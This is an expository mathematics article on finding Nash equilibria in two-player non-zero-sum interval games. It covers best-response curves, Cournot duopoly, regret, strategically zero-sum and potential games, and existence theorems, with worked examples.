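# Finding Nash equilibria of two-player non-zero-sum games on bounded intervals with best-response curves

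## Two players, two intervals, and the curves of their best responses

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Games in which two players each pick a number from a bounded interval, and their payoffs need not add up to zero, are among the smallest in which finding an equilibrium takes work. The numbers may stand for quantities, prices or amounts of effort. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, call these interval games. The usual method is to work out each player's best reply to every choice the other might make, draw the two sets of replies as curves in one square, and look for the points where the curves meet.

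### Actions, payoffs and best responses

Player 1 picks a number x and player 2 picks a number y, neither seeing the other's choice. These numbers are called actions. Each player chooses from an action interval, which is a bounded interval that includes its endpoints. Both intervals are [0, 1] unless stated otherwise. This loses no generality, because any other such interval can be rescaled to [0, 1]. A pair of actions (x, y) is then a point in the unit square.

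The payoff functions u1(x, y) and u2(x, y) give what each player receives at that point. Each player wants a large payoff and has no interest in the other's, except through its effect on what the other will do. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss:

u1(x, y) + u2(x, y) = 0 for every x and y.

Otherwise it is non-zero-sum. Heller and Winter use "zero sum" more loosely, for payoffs that add up to any constant. The difference is harmless because subtracting a constant from one player's payoff doesn't change which action that player prefers.

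A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other against a given action of the opponent. For player 1 facing y, b1(y) is the x that maximizes u1(x, y), so that

u1(b1(y), y) ≥ u1(x′, y) for every x′ in [0, 1].

For player 2 facing x, b2(x) is likewise the y that maximizes u2(x, y). The points (b1(y), y) trace one curve in the square as y runs from 0 to 1, and the points (x, b2(x)) trace another as x does. Economists often call these reaction curves, as Amir and De Castro (2013) do in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses*. With x on the horizontal axis, player 2's curve is an ordinary graph, while player 1's is a graph on its side, read from a height y across to b1(y), which is easy to forget when drawing it.

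A pure equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other:

x = b1(y) and y = b2(x).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that lies on both best-response curves, so the equilibria are the points where the curves meet. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) requires each player's strategy to maximize that player's payoff while the other players' strategies stay fixed. This condition covers only changes by one player at a time, so the two players might still do better by changing their strategies together.

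### Two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same good. Firm 1 produces x, firm 2 produces y, production costs nothing, and the market price is 1 - x - y. Each firm earns its quantity times the price:

u1(x, y) = x(1 - x - y), u2(x, y) = y(1 - x - y).

The model derives from an 1838 work by the French economist Augustin Cournot. His chapter on competition, reprinted in English in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (Cournot, 2008), starts with a monopolist who has one spring, then imagines two proprietors with two springs.

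To find b1(y), hold y fixed. Firm 1's payoff is then (1 - y)x - x², a parabola that opens downward and equals zero at x = 0 and at x = 1 - y. Its peak lies halfway between, so

b1(y) = (1 - y)/2,

which always falls inside [0, 1]. The firms are interchangeable, so b2(x) = (1 - x)/2. Both curves are straight lines. Player 1's runs from (1/2, 0), where firm 1 has the market to itself, to (0, 1), where firm 2 produces so much that firm 1 does best to produce nothing. Player 2's runs from (0, 1/2) to (1, 0).

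The lines cross where x = (1 - y)/2 and y = (1 - x)/2 both hold. Rewriting these as 2x + y = 1 and x + 2y = 1 and subtracting gives x = y, so 3x = 1. The only crossing is (1/3, 1/3), where the price is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. Heller and Winter report the same equilibrium and payoffs.

We can check the answer against the definition. If firm 2 produces 1/3, firm 1 earns x(2/3 - x), which is 1/9 (about 0.111) at x = 1/3, 5/48 (about 0.104) at x = 1/4, and 1/12 (about 0.083) at x = 1/2. The game is not zero-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 2/9 at the equilibrium and to 0 when neither firm produces anything.

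The course notes *NE in continuous games* (2025) use the same model with a general market size M and unit cost c, and derive best-response curves of the form (M - c - s)/2, where s is the rival's quantity. The notes describe drawing the curves and finding their intersection as straightforward in principle, which is true for two straight lines. In other games, a curve can bend and cross the other several times, or jump and miss it altogether.

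### Random choices, regret and near-equilibria

So far each player has settled on one action, which is called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the action interval, from which the player draws an action at random. Write p for player 1's distribution and q for player 2's, and let the two draws be independent. The payoff is then an expected value:

U1(p, q) = ∫∫ u1(x, y) dp(x) dq(y),

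with U2 defined in the same way from u2. This is the form that Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2007), in *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games*, use for games with continuous payoffs. A mixed equilibrium is a pair (p, q) in which neither player gains by switching to another distribution:

U1(p, q) ≥ U1(p′, q) and U2(p, q) ≥ U2(p, q′) for all p′ and q′.

A pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium in which each player's distribution puts all its weight on one action. Continuous payoffs on bounded closed intervals guarantee that a mixed equilibrium exists, but not a pure one.

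Suppose firm 2 tosses a fair coin and produces 0 on heads and 2/3 on tails. Firm 1's expected payoff is the average of x(1 - x) and x(1/3 - x), which is x(2/3 - x), the same as if firm 2 always produced 1/3. So firm 1's best response is still 1/3. Against x = 1/3, firm 2 sells nothing on heads and drives the price to zero on tails, so it earns nothing either way, whereas it would earn 1/9 by producing 1/3.

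That missed 1/9 is firm 2's regret. A player's regret is the most the player could gain by deviating alone:

r1(p, q) = max over x of U1(x, q) - U1(p, q),

and similarly r2 for player 2. Here U1(x, q) is the expected payoff from playing x for certain. The maximum runs over single actions only, although a player might also deviate to another mixture. Nothing is missed, because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from the actions in it, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, likewise state the equilibrium condition for single actions and derive the condition for mixtures from it.

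A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both regrets are zero. An epsilon-equilibrium relaxes this and allows each player a regret of at most some small number ε:

r1(p, q) ≤ ε and r2(p, q) ≤ ε.

Peng and Peng treat "regret at most ε" and "ε-Nash equilibrium" as synonyms, and *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) gives the same inequality, again testing only single actions. Regret is useful in practice because a computer usually returns an approximate answer, and regret measures how far that answer falls short of equilibrium.

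For the two firms regret has a simple form. Completing the square gives

u1(x, y) = ((1 - y)/2)² - (x - (1 - y)/2)²,

so firm 1's regret at (x, y) is (x - (1 - y)/2)², the squared horizontal distance from the point to firm 1's curve. At (1/4, 1/4) the best response is 3/8, and each firm's regret is (1/8)² = 1/64. The pair is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium for any ε of 1/64 or more. Whether 1/64 is small depends on the scale of the payoffs. Here it is about 14 per cent of what a firm earns at the equilibrium, which most people would not call negligible.

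### From two unknowns to one

A fixed point of a map f is a value z for which f(z) = z. Equilibria are fixed points, and Nash's first proof that they exist relies on this. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) said that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best reply to the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. With two players and single-valued best responses, the map sends the pair (x, y) to (b1(y), b2(x)), and finding an equilibrium means searching the whole square for a pair that the map leaves unchanged.

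Substitution cuts the search down to a line. Define the composite map

h(x) = b1(b2(x)).

The function h maps an action x of player 1 to player 2's best response to x, and then maps that response to player 1's best response to it. The fixed points of h are exactly player 1's actions in the pure equilibria.

Suppose first that h(x) = x, and let y = b2(x). Then y is a best response to x. Also, b1(y) = b1(b2(x)) = h(x) = x, so x is a best response to y. Hence (x, y) is a pure equilibrium.

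Suppose (x, y) is a pure equilibrium. Then y = b2(x) and x = b1(y). Substituting the first equation into the second gives x = b1(b2(x)) = h(x), so x is a fixed point of h.

If b2 is single-valued, each fixed point x of h comes with exactly one y, b2(x), so the game has as many pure equilibria as h has fixed points. To find them, one can plot h against the diagonal and look for intersections, or solve h(x) - x = 0. Using b2(b1(y)) instead works equally well, and the algebra is sometimes easier.

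For the two firms,

h(x) = (1 - (1 - x)/2)/2 = (1 + x)/4.

This line rises from 1/4 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1. Setting (1 + x)/4 = x gives x = 1/3, and then y = b2(1/3) = 1/3, as before. An exercise in *NE in continuous games* applies the same steps to a less symmetric game, with u1 = x(y - x) and u2 = y(1 - x - y). The best responses are b1(y) = y/2 and b2(x) = (1 - x)/2. The composite map h(x) = (1 - x)/4 has its only fixed point at x = 1/5, so the equilibrium is (1/5, 2/5).

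The composite map is a device for solving equations and does not describe a sequence of moves. The players still choose once, at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's choice.

### When a best response is a set

Several actions may tie for the maximum. Then b1(y) is the set of all of them, and the equals signs in the definition of a pure equilibrium become membership signs: x ∈ b1(y) and y ∈ b2(x). The composite map becomes a set too. To form h(x), take every y in b2(x), collect all of player 1's best responses to each of them, and put them together:

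h(x) = the union of b1(y) over all y in b2(x).

A fixed point is now an x that belongs to its own image, x ∈ h(x). Ghiselli Ricci (2021), in *A note on a Tarski type fixed-point theorem*, states the result for such set-valued maps: a two-player game on closed bounded intervals has no pure equilibrium if and only if the composite map has no fixed point. An action z belongs to h(x) exactly when some y is a best response to x and z is a best response to that y. Setting z = x shows that x is a fixed point exactly when (x, y) is a pure equilibrium for some y.

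The last step, recovering y, changes, as a small amendment to the two-firm example shows. In the version above, the price is negative when x + y exceeds 1. The course notes set it to zero there instead, so with M = 1 and no costs, firm 1 earns x·max(1 - x - y, 0). For y below 1, firm 1's best response is still (1 - y)/2. At y = 1, the price is zero whatever firm 1 does, so every quantity earns nothing and b1(1) is the whole interval [0, 1]. The same holds for firm 2 when x = 1.

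So b2(1) = [0, 1], and h(1) is the union of b1(y) over every y from 0 to 1, which is again [0, 1]. Since this contains 1, x = 1 is a second fixed point alongside 1/3. It forms an equilibrium only with y = 1, because for any smaller y firm 1's best response is at most 1/2. The second equilibrium is therefore (1, 1), where both firms overproduce and earn nothing. A drawing of only the two straight lines would not show it. In other games, a single fixed point of h may form equilibria with several values of y.

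### The two running games

Two further games, both non-zero-sum, serve as worked examples below. In each, both players choose actions from [0, 1] and have polynomial payoffs.

The three-equilibrium game has payoffs

u1(x, y) = -(x - 3y² + 2y³)²,

u2(x, y) = -(y - 0.1 - 0.8x)².

The jump game has payoffs

u1(x, y) = -(x - 0.2)²(x - 0.8)² + 0.05x(0.5 - y),

u2(x, y) = -(y - 0.26 - x²)².

The first has three pure equilibria and the second has none.

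## What is lost when the payoffs do not sum to zero

The three equilibria of the first running game could not occur in a zero-sum game. If each player in a zero-sum game has only one best response to every action, the two best-response curves meet at most once. Zero-sum games have several such properties, all of which can fail when the payoffs don't sum to zero. Some non-zero-sum games keep most of these properties because they are strategically equivalent to zero-sum games, and a short calculation with derivatives is enough to identify them.

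### What a zero-sum game guarantees

In a zero-sum game u2 = -u1, so player 1 wants u1 to be large and player 2 wants it to be small. Suppose player 1 plans for the worst. A mixed strategy p secures at least the smallest value of U1(p, q) over all q, and the best guarantee of this sort is

max over p of min over q of U1(p, q).

Player 2, planning in the same way, can hold player 1 down to

min over q of max over p of U1(p, q).

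Player 1's guarantee cannot exceed player 2's ceiling. In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, by which the two are equal in games with finitely many actions. Their common number v is the value of the game. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* also gives Ville's version for continuous payoffs, which covers every continuous zero-sum game on bounded closed intervals. If u1 is also concave in x and convex in y, then by a theorem of Ky Fan the equality also holds when players use only single actions, so the game has a pure equilibrium.

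One of Raghavan's examples is a guessing game with three cards. Player 1 picks a card, player 2 guesses until correct, hearing "high" or "low" after each miss, and then pays player 1 one unit per guess. Without randomizing, player 1 can guarantee receiving only 1, and player 2 can't guarantee paying less than 2. Randomizing closes this gap at 9/5. If player 1 picks cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, the average payment is at least 9/5 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can mix guessing plans to keep the average at or below 9/5 whatever player 1 does.

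In a zero-sum game, a strategy is optimal if it guarantees the highest payoff that any strategy can guarantee. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, prove that if the game has an equilibrium in the strategies under consideration, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the optimal ones. Player 1 can therefore find an equilibrium strategy without predicting anything about player 2.

In a finite game the search is a linear program, that is, the maximization of a linear function under linear constraints. If a(i, j) is player 1's payoff from row i and column j, player 1 looks for probabilities p(i) that make v as large as possible subject to

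Σ p(i)·a(i, j) ≥ v for every column j.

Player 2's problem is the dual of this program, so solving one solves both. Finite non-zero-sum games cannot in general be reduced this way and are much harder to solve.

The optimal strategies also form a convex set, so any average of two optimal strategies is optimal. Player 1's optimal strategies are those with U1(p, y) ≥ v for every y. Since U1 is linear in p, if two strategies satisfy these inequalities, any average of the two also satisfies them. A player may therefore have many optimal strategies, but not two isolated ones.

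### Why the equilibria are interchangeable

Suppose a zero-sum game has two equilibria, (p, q) and (p′, q′). Write U for player 1's expected payoff. Then

U(p, q) ≥ U(p′, q), because p is a best response to q,

U(p′, q) ≥ U(p′, q′), because q′ is a best response to p′,

U(p′, q′) ≥ U(p, q′), because p′ is a best response to q′,

U(p, q′) ≥ U(p, q), because q is a best response to p.

The chain begins and ends with U(p, q), so all four numbers are equal, and both equilibria have the same payoffs. Against q′, the strategy p gives the same payoff as p′, which is a best response, so p is also a best response to q′. By the same reasoning, q′ is a best response to p. Hence (p, q′) is an equilibrium, and so is (p′, q), which means the players can choose their strategies from different equilibria and still reach an equilibrium.

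The zero-sum assumption is used in the two lines about player 2. Since q′ is a best response to p′, U2(p′, q′) ≥ U2(p′, q). Substituting U2 = -U turns this into U(p′, q′) ≤ U(p′, q). In any other game, the four lines concern two separate functions and cannot be combined into a chain of inequalities.

Interchangeability also explains why the best-response curves of a zero-sum game meet at most once when best responses are single-valued. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) were pure equilibria with x ≠ x′, then (x′, y) would be one too, and y would have two best responses, x and x′. The same argument rules out two different values of y.

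Chin, Parthasarathy and Raghavan proved in *Structure of Equilibria in N-person Non-cooperative Games* that if the set of mixed equilibria of a finite two-player game is convex, the equilibria are interchangeable. They note that the converse always holds. With three players, convexity no longer guarantees interchangeability.

### A coordination game without these properties

Two people want to meet at place A or place B. Player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B, but both would rather meet than not. Each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

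| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This can be rewritten as a game on intervals. Let x be the probability with which player 1 chooses A, and y the probability with which player 2 does. The expected payoffs are

u1(x, y) = 2xy + (1 - x)(1 - y),

u2(x, y) = xy + 2(1 - x)(1 - y).

The derivative of u1 with respect to x is 3y - 1, so player 1's best response is 0 when y < 1/3, 1 when y > 1/3, and any x when y = 1/3. The derivative of u2 with respect to y is 3x - 2, so player 2's best response jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 2/3. The two step-shaped curves meet at (0, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 1).

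There is no single value, because player 1 receives 1, 2/3 and 2 at these equilibria. The equilibria are also not interchangeable. If player 1 goes to A, as in one equilibrium, and player 2 goes to B, as in another, they miss each other and get nothing. The chain of inequalities in the proof above would require U1(B, A) ≥ U1(B, B), which is false here because the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

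The set of equilibria is not convex either. At the midpoint between the equilibria (0, 0) and (1, 1), each player tosses a fair coin. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3/4, but going to A for certain would raise it to 1, so the midpoint is not an equilibrium.

Maximizing the worst-case payoff no longer leads to an equilibrium either. Player 1's worst-case payoff from x is the smaller of 2x and 1 - x, which is largest at x = 1/3. Player 2's worst-case payoff from y is the smaller of y and 2(1 - y), which is largest at y = 2/3. Each choice guarantees 2/3. But against y = 2/3 player 1 could get 4/3 by going to A, so (1/3, 2/3) is not an equilibrium.

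Games that aren't about coordination can also have several equilibria with different payoffs. *On the analytics of infinite game theory problems* (Gambarova and Glycopantis, 2021) works out the game of Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. This game also has three equilibria, with payoffs (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2).

### Any two continuous curves can be best-response curves

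If each player's payoff in a zero-sum game is strictly concave in that player's own action, best responses are single-valued and there is at most one equilibrium. In a non-zero-sum game, the same assumption does not limit the number of equilibria.

Take any two continuous functions f and g from [0, 1] to [0, 1], and let

u1(x, y) = -(x - f(y))²,

u2(x, y) = -(y - g(x))².

Player 1's payoff is never positive, and it reaches zero only at x = f(y), which lies in the action interval. So b1 = f, and likewise b2 = g. Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action, since its second derivative in that action is -2 everywhere. Any two continuous curves, one giving x as a function of y and the other giving y as a function of x, are the best-response curves of some game of this form. The three-equilibrium game is one example.

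The curves can therefore cross as often as one likes. Let g(x) = x and

f(y) = y + sin(nπy)/(nπ)

for a positive whole number n. The slope of f is 1 + cos(nπy), which is never negative, so f climbs from 0 to 1 without leaving the interval. Since g(x) = x, the composite map is h = f, and its fixed points are the places where the sine is zero: 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The game has n + 1 pure equilibria. With n = 10 there are eleven, although the two curves are never more than about 0.032 apart.

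There can even be infinitely many equilibria. Let E be any nonempty closed subset of [0, 1], and let m be its largest element. Keep g(x) = x, and let f(y) be y plus the distance from y to E when y ≤ m, and m when y > m. This f is continuous, and its fixed points are exactly the elements of E. So all we can say about the equilibrium set of every such game is that it is nonempty and closed.

Both players get a payoff of zero at every equilibrium of these games. Adding 10y to u1 makes player 1's payoff differ between equilibria but leaves b1 unchanged, because player 1 can't influence y. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2020) make the same point for quadratic payoffs in *Best response algorithms in ratio-bounded games*. A uniqueness theorem for non-zero-sum games needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how steep the curves are.

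### A whole line of equilibria

Very simple payoffs can produce infinitely many equilibria. Let

u1(x, y) = xy - x²/2,

u2(x, y) = xy - y²/2.

The derivative of u1 in x is y - x, so player 1's best response is b1(y) = y. Player 2's best response is likewise to match player 1. Both curves therefore lie on the diagonal of the square, and every pair (x, x) is an equilibrium. Each player's payoff at (x, x) is x²/2, which rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1/2 at (1, 1). Both players prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0), but at (0, 0) neither can gain by changing only their own choice.

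These equilibria form a straight line segment, which is a convex set, but they are not interchangeable, because pairing 0.2 from one equilibrium with 0.7 from another does not make a third. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Chin and colleagues, which concerns mixed strategies in finite games. Averaging two actions is different from randomizing between them. If player 2 plays 0.2 and 0.7 with equal probability, player 1's expected payoff is 0.45x - x²/2, and the only best response is to play 0.45 with certainty. So the players are not at an equilibrium if they both randomize in this way, and the set of mixed equilibria is not convex.

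A small change in one player's payoff can also reduce the line of equilibria to one or two points. If player 1's payoff is 0.9xy - x²/2 instead, the best response becomes 0.9y and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). With 1.1xy - x²/2, the best response is 1.1y, capped at 1, and the equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

### A first check: is the game zero-sum in disguise?

Multiplying a player's payoff by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the other player's action, does not change that player's best responses. If such changes turn a game into a zero-sum game, the two games have the same equilibria, so checking for this first can make drawing the best-response curves unnecessary.

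The cross-partial of u1, written u1_xy, is the derivative of u1 in x and then in y. It measures how player 1's gain from raising x varies with y. Terms that depend on only one of the two actions drop out of it, which makes it a good tool for seeing past them. Suppose the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable and, for some constant k > 0,

u1_xy = -k·u2_xy at every (x, y).

Then S = u1 + k·u2 has a cross-partial of zero everywhere. Integrating in x and then in y gives S(x, y) = S(x, 0) + S(0, y) - S(0, 0), so S splits into a part that depends on x alone and a part that depends on y alone:

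u1(x, y) + k·u2(x, y) = a(x) + c(y).

Now define

w1(x, y) = u1(x, y) - c(y),

w2(x, y) = k·u2(x, y) - a(x).

The payoffs w1 and w2 add up to zero. Player 1 has the same best responses under w1 as under u1, because player 1 does not control c(y), and player 2 has the same best responses under w2 as under u2. This remains true when the opponent randomizes. The original game therefore has the same pure and mixed equilibria as a zero-sum game, and these equilibria are interchangeable.

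*Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) proves the case k = 1, in which the two cross-partials sum to zero, and shows that the condition is necessary and sufficient. The constant k allows for players who measure their payoffs in different units.

Moulin and Vial named this class in *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978). They characterized it as the games in which no scheme from a large family for coordinating the players' random choices can improve on an equilibrium where every action has positive probability. For finite games, *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) describes an earlier algorithm that computes the equivalent zero-sum game in O(m³n³) steps, where m and n are the numbers of actions.

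Unlike in the zero-sum game, the original payoffs can differ between equilibria. If v is the value of the zero-sum game, then at an equilibrium (p, q) player 1 receives v plus the average of c(y) under q, and player 2 receives the average of a(x) under p, minus v, all divided by k. In the extreme case where u1 = y and u2 = x, both cross-partials are zero and neither player can affect their own payoff, so every pair of actions is an equilibrium, with payoffs anywhere from 0 to 1.

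Still, the players never disagree about which equilibrium is best. Each player's payoff depends only on which optimal strategy the other uses. Since the strategies are interchangeable, the players can combine the q that is best for player 1 with the p that is best for player 2 to get an equilibrium at least as good for both as any other. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) attributes the finite-game version of this result to Moulin and Vial.

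### The same test with the opposite sign

Suppose instead that, for some constant k > 0,

u1_xy = k·u2_xy at every (x, y).

Now the difference u1 - k·u2 has a cross-partial of zero and splits into a(x) + c(y). Let

P(x, y) = u1(x, y) - c(y) = k·u2(x, y) + a(x).

P changes by the same amount as u1 when player 1 changes x, and by k times as much as u2 when player 2 changes y. This makes P a weighted potential, and a game that has one is a weighted potential game. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives the test for k = 1, which is that the two cross-partials are equal.

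If the potential P is continuous, it has a maximum on the square. At a maximizer (x, y), changing x alone cannot raise P, so it cannot raise u1. Likewise, changing y alone cannot raise u2. The maximizer is therefore a pure equilibrium, so maximizing P is enough to find one.

A point that maximizes the potential may not be the only equilibrium. In the coordination game, both cross-partials equal 3, and P(x, y) = 3xy - x - 2y is a potential. Its maximum is 0, at (0, 0) and (1, 1). At the remaining equilibrium, (2/3, 1/3), P is -2/3. Neither player can raise P from there alone, but the two could together, so maximizing P would miss this equilibrium. In the game with the line of equilibria, every point on the diagonal maximizes the potential P(x, y) = -(x - y)²/2.

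A game can satisfy both conditions only if both cross-partials are zero everywhere. Each player's best actions then do not depend on what the other does. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) describes such games as involving only self-interactions.

### Quadratic games

In a quadratic game the payoffs have the form

u1(x, y) = -a1·x² + l1·x + d1·xy + p1(y),

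u2(x, y) = -a2·y² + l2·y + d2·xy + p2(x),

with a1 and a2 positive. The cross-partials are the constants d1 and d2. If they have the same sign, the game is a weighted potential game with k = d1/d2. If they have opposite signs, it is strategically zero-sum with k = -d1/d2. If one of them is zero, that player's best response is a constant, which makes the game easy to solve anyway. Caruso and colleagues single out the cases in which d1 and d2 are both positive, with an explicit potential, and in which d1 = -d2, which they call antipotential.

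In the opening example, both firms' payoffs have a cross-partial derivative of -1, so the game has a potential, P(x, y) = x + y - x² - xy - y². This function is strictly concave, and its only maximum is at (1/3, 1/3), the equilibrium found from the best-response curves.

The game with u1 = x(y - x) and u2 = y(1 - x - y), which also appeared above, has cross-partials of 1 and -1, so it is strategically zero-sum with k = 1. The sum of the payoffs is -x² + y - y². Taking a(x) = -x² and c(y) = y - y² gives

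w1(x, y) = xy - x² - y + y².

For a given x, player 2 minimizes w1 at y = (1 - x)/2, which leaves player 1 with -x² - (1 - x)²/4. This is largest at x = 1/5, where y = 2/5. The minimax calculation therefore gives the equilibrium (1/5, 2/5) without intersecting the best-response curves. The value of the zero-sum game is -1/5, and adding c(2/5) = 6/25 gives player 1's original payoff, 1/25.

### A contest for a prize

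In a lottery contest two players spend effort x and y on a prize, and each wins with a probability proportional to effort. If the prize is worth V1 to player 1 and V2 to player 2, the payoffs are

u1(x, y) = V1·x/(x + y) - x,

u2(x, y) = V2·y/(x + y) - y.

In a lottery contest, efforts have to stay above some small positive number. Otherwise a player has no best response to an opponent's zero effort, because any positive effort wins the prize for certain and half that effort would also win it (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023, *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*).

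The cross-partials are

u1_xy = V1·(x - y)/(x + y)³,

u2_xy = -V2·(x - y)/(x + y)³.

Both change sign where x = y, but their ratio is constant, so the game is strategically zero-sum with k = V1/V2. An equivalent zero-sum payoff for player 1 is

w1(x, y) = V1·x/(x + y) - x + (V1/V2)·y.

This is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, so there is at most one equilibrium. Setting the derivatives to zero gives V1·y = (x + y)² and V2·x = (x + y)², and hence

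x = V1²·V2/(V1 + V2)², y = V1·V2²/(V1 + V2)²,

provided that these efforts lie in the action intervals. With V1 = 1 and V2 = 1/2 they are 2/9 and 1/9, and the payoffs are 4/9 and 1/18.

Player 1's best response is √(V1·y) - y, as long as this effort is allowed. It rises and then falls as y grows, so the underlying zero-sum structure is hard to see in a plot.

A game that fails the cross-partial test has no weighted potential, but it may still have other useful structure. The contest fails the test when the prize is worth 1 to both players, because the cross-partials have opposite signs. Yet Ghosh and Goldberg use a function that works almost like a potential, which for two players is (x + y)³/3 - xy plus a constant. Minimizing it in x gives player 1's best response, x = √y - y, and minimizing it in y gives player 2's. The function does not reproduce the payoff differences between other actions.

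### Payoffs with kinks, and the running games

Some payoffs have no cross-partial at certain points. For these, Hwang and Rey-Bellet use a four-point version of the test. For any x, x′, y and y′, let

D1 = u1(x, y) - u1(x′, y) - u1(x, y′) + u1(x′, y′),

and define D2 from u2 in the same way. The conditions become D1 = -k·D2 and D1 = k·D2, for every choice of the four numbers. The two-firm game in which the price cannot fall below zero fails both. With x = 1, x′ = 0, y = 1/2 and y′ = 0, D1 is 0 and D2 is -1/4, which no positive k can reconcile. The price floor, which added the second equilibrium at (1, 1), also destroyed the potential.

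In the three-equilibrium game the cross-partials are

u1_xy = 12y(1 - y), u2_xy = 1.6.

The ratio of these cross-partials is 7.5y(1 - y), which is 0 at y = 0 and 1.875 at y = 1/2. Since it isn't constant, the game is neither strategically zero-sum nor a weighted potential game. The jump game has cross-partials of -0.05 and 4x, whose ratio also varies, so it is neither type of game. Its lack of a pure equilibrium also rules out a weighted potential, because a continuous weighted potential game always has a pure equilibrium. The equilibria of both games therefore have to be found from the best responses.

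## What is guaranteed to exist, and under which conditions

The jump game has no pure equilibrium, but existence theorems guarantee that it has a mixed one before we calculate anything. Some of these theorems require only that the players have finitely many actions, while others require payoffs that are continuous, have a single peak, or jump only in certain ways.

### Finite games

Every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has a mixed equilibrium. Nash proved this in less than a page using Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem, which David Gale had suggested to simplify the proof.

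The theorem is about a map φ that sends each point z of a set S to a subset φ(z) of S. The map has a fixed point, z ∈ φ(z), under these conditions:

- S is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex.
- φ(z) is nonempty and convex for every z.
- φ has a closed graph. If zₙ → z and wₙ → w, with wₙ ∈ φ(zₙ) for every n, then w ∈ φ(z).

In Nash's argument, S is the set of all pairs (p, q) of mixed strategies, and φ(p, q) is the set of pairs (p′, q′) in which p′ is a best response to q and q′ is a best response to p. A mixed strategy over m actions is a list of m nonnegative probabilities that add up to 1, so S is closed, bounded and convex. Best responses exist because a continuous function on a nonempty closed bounded set has a maximum. Any weighted average of two best responses to the same strategy earns the same maximum, so φ has convex values. The graph of φ is closed because expected payoffs are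 continuous, so the limit of a sequence of best responses is a best response to the limit of the opponent's strategies. Kakutani's theorem then gives a pair in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

An example on [0, 1] shows that neither a closed graph nor convex values alone guarantee that φ has a fixed point. Let φ send every x below 0.5 to 0.8, every x above 0.5 to 0.2, and 0.5 itself to both numbers. The graph is closed, but φ(0.5) = {0.2, 0.8} is not convex, and there is no fixed point. Removing 0.2 from φ(0.5) makes every value convex, but the graph is no longer closed, since points just above 0.5 still go to 0.2, and there is still no fixed point. If φ(0.5) is instead the whole interval [0.2, 0.8], both conditions hold and 0.5 is a fixed point.

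Player 1's best response in the jump game has the same kind of gap. At y = 0.5 the payoff is -(x - 0.2)²(x - 0.8)², which is largest only at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. If player 1 can randomize, every mixture of these two actions is also a best response, so the set of best responses no longer has a gap.

A mixed equilibrium can also fail to exist when S is unbounded. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, recall an example by Abraham Wald in which each player names a positive integer and the larger one wins. Whatever distribution the opponent uses, a player can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by naming a large enough number. The players can't both win with probability close to 1, so this game has no mixed equilibrium.

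### Continuous payoffs: a mixed equilibrium

In 1952 Irving Glicksberg proved that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever finitely many players have continuous payoffs and compact action sets, which include closed bounded intervals. *Existence of equilibrium pairs in continuous games* (Owen, 1976) proves the two-player case on the square, without assuming that the payoffs sum to zero. A proof for this case can start from Nash's theorem for finite games.

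Choose a small number α > 0. A continuous function on a closed square is uniformly continuous, so there is a distance δ such that moving both actions by at most δ changes neither payoff by more than α. Lay a finite grid over [0, 1], fine enough that every action lies within δ of a grid point, and let g(x) be the grid point nearest to x. Now define

v1(x, y) = u1(g(x), g(y)), v2(x, y) = u2(g(x), g(y)).

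These payoffs lie within α of the original ones everywhere. They depend only on the grid points, so the new game is in effect finite, and Nash's theorem gives it an equilibrium (p, q) on the grid. Write V1 for player 1's expected payoff in the new game. Then for every x,

U1(x, q) ≤ V1(x, q) + α ≤ V1(p, q) + α ≤ U1(p, q) + 2α.

The outer inequalities hold because the payoffs of the two games differ by at most α, and the middle one holds because p is a best response to q in the new game. Player 1's regret in the original game is therefore at most 2α, and the same argument gives the same bound for player 2.

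The 2α bound holds for any finite game whose payoffs stay within α of the original game's. Rounding to a grid allows a tighter bound. The two games agree at the grid points, so V1(p, q) = U1(p, q), which removes one α from the bound. Since q puts all its weight on the grid, only the deviation x needs rounding. A player's regret is therefore at most the largest change in their payoff when their own action moves to the nearest grid point.

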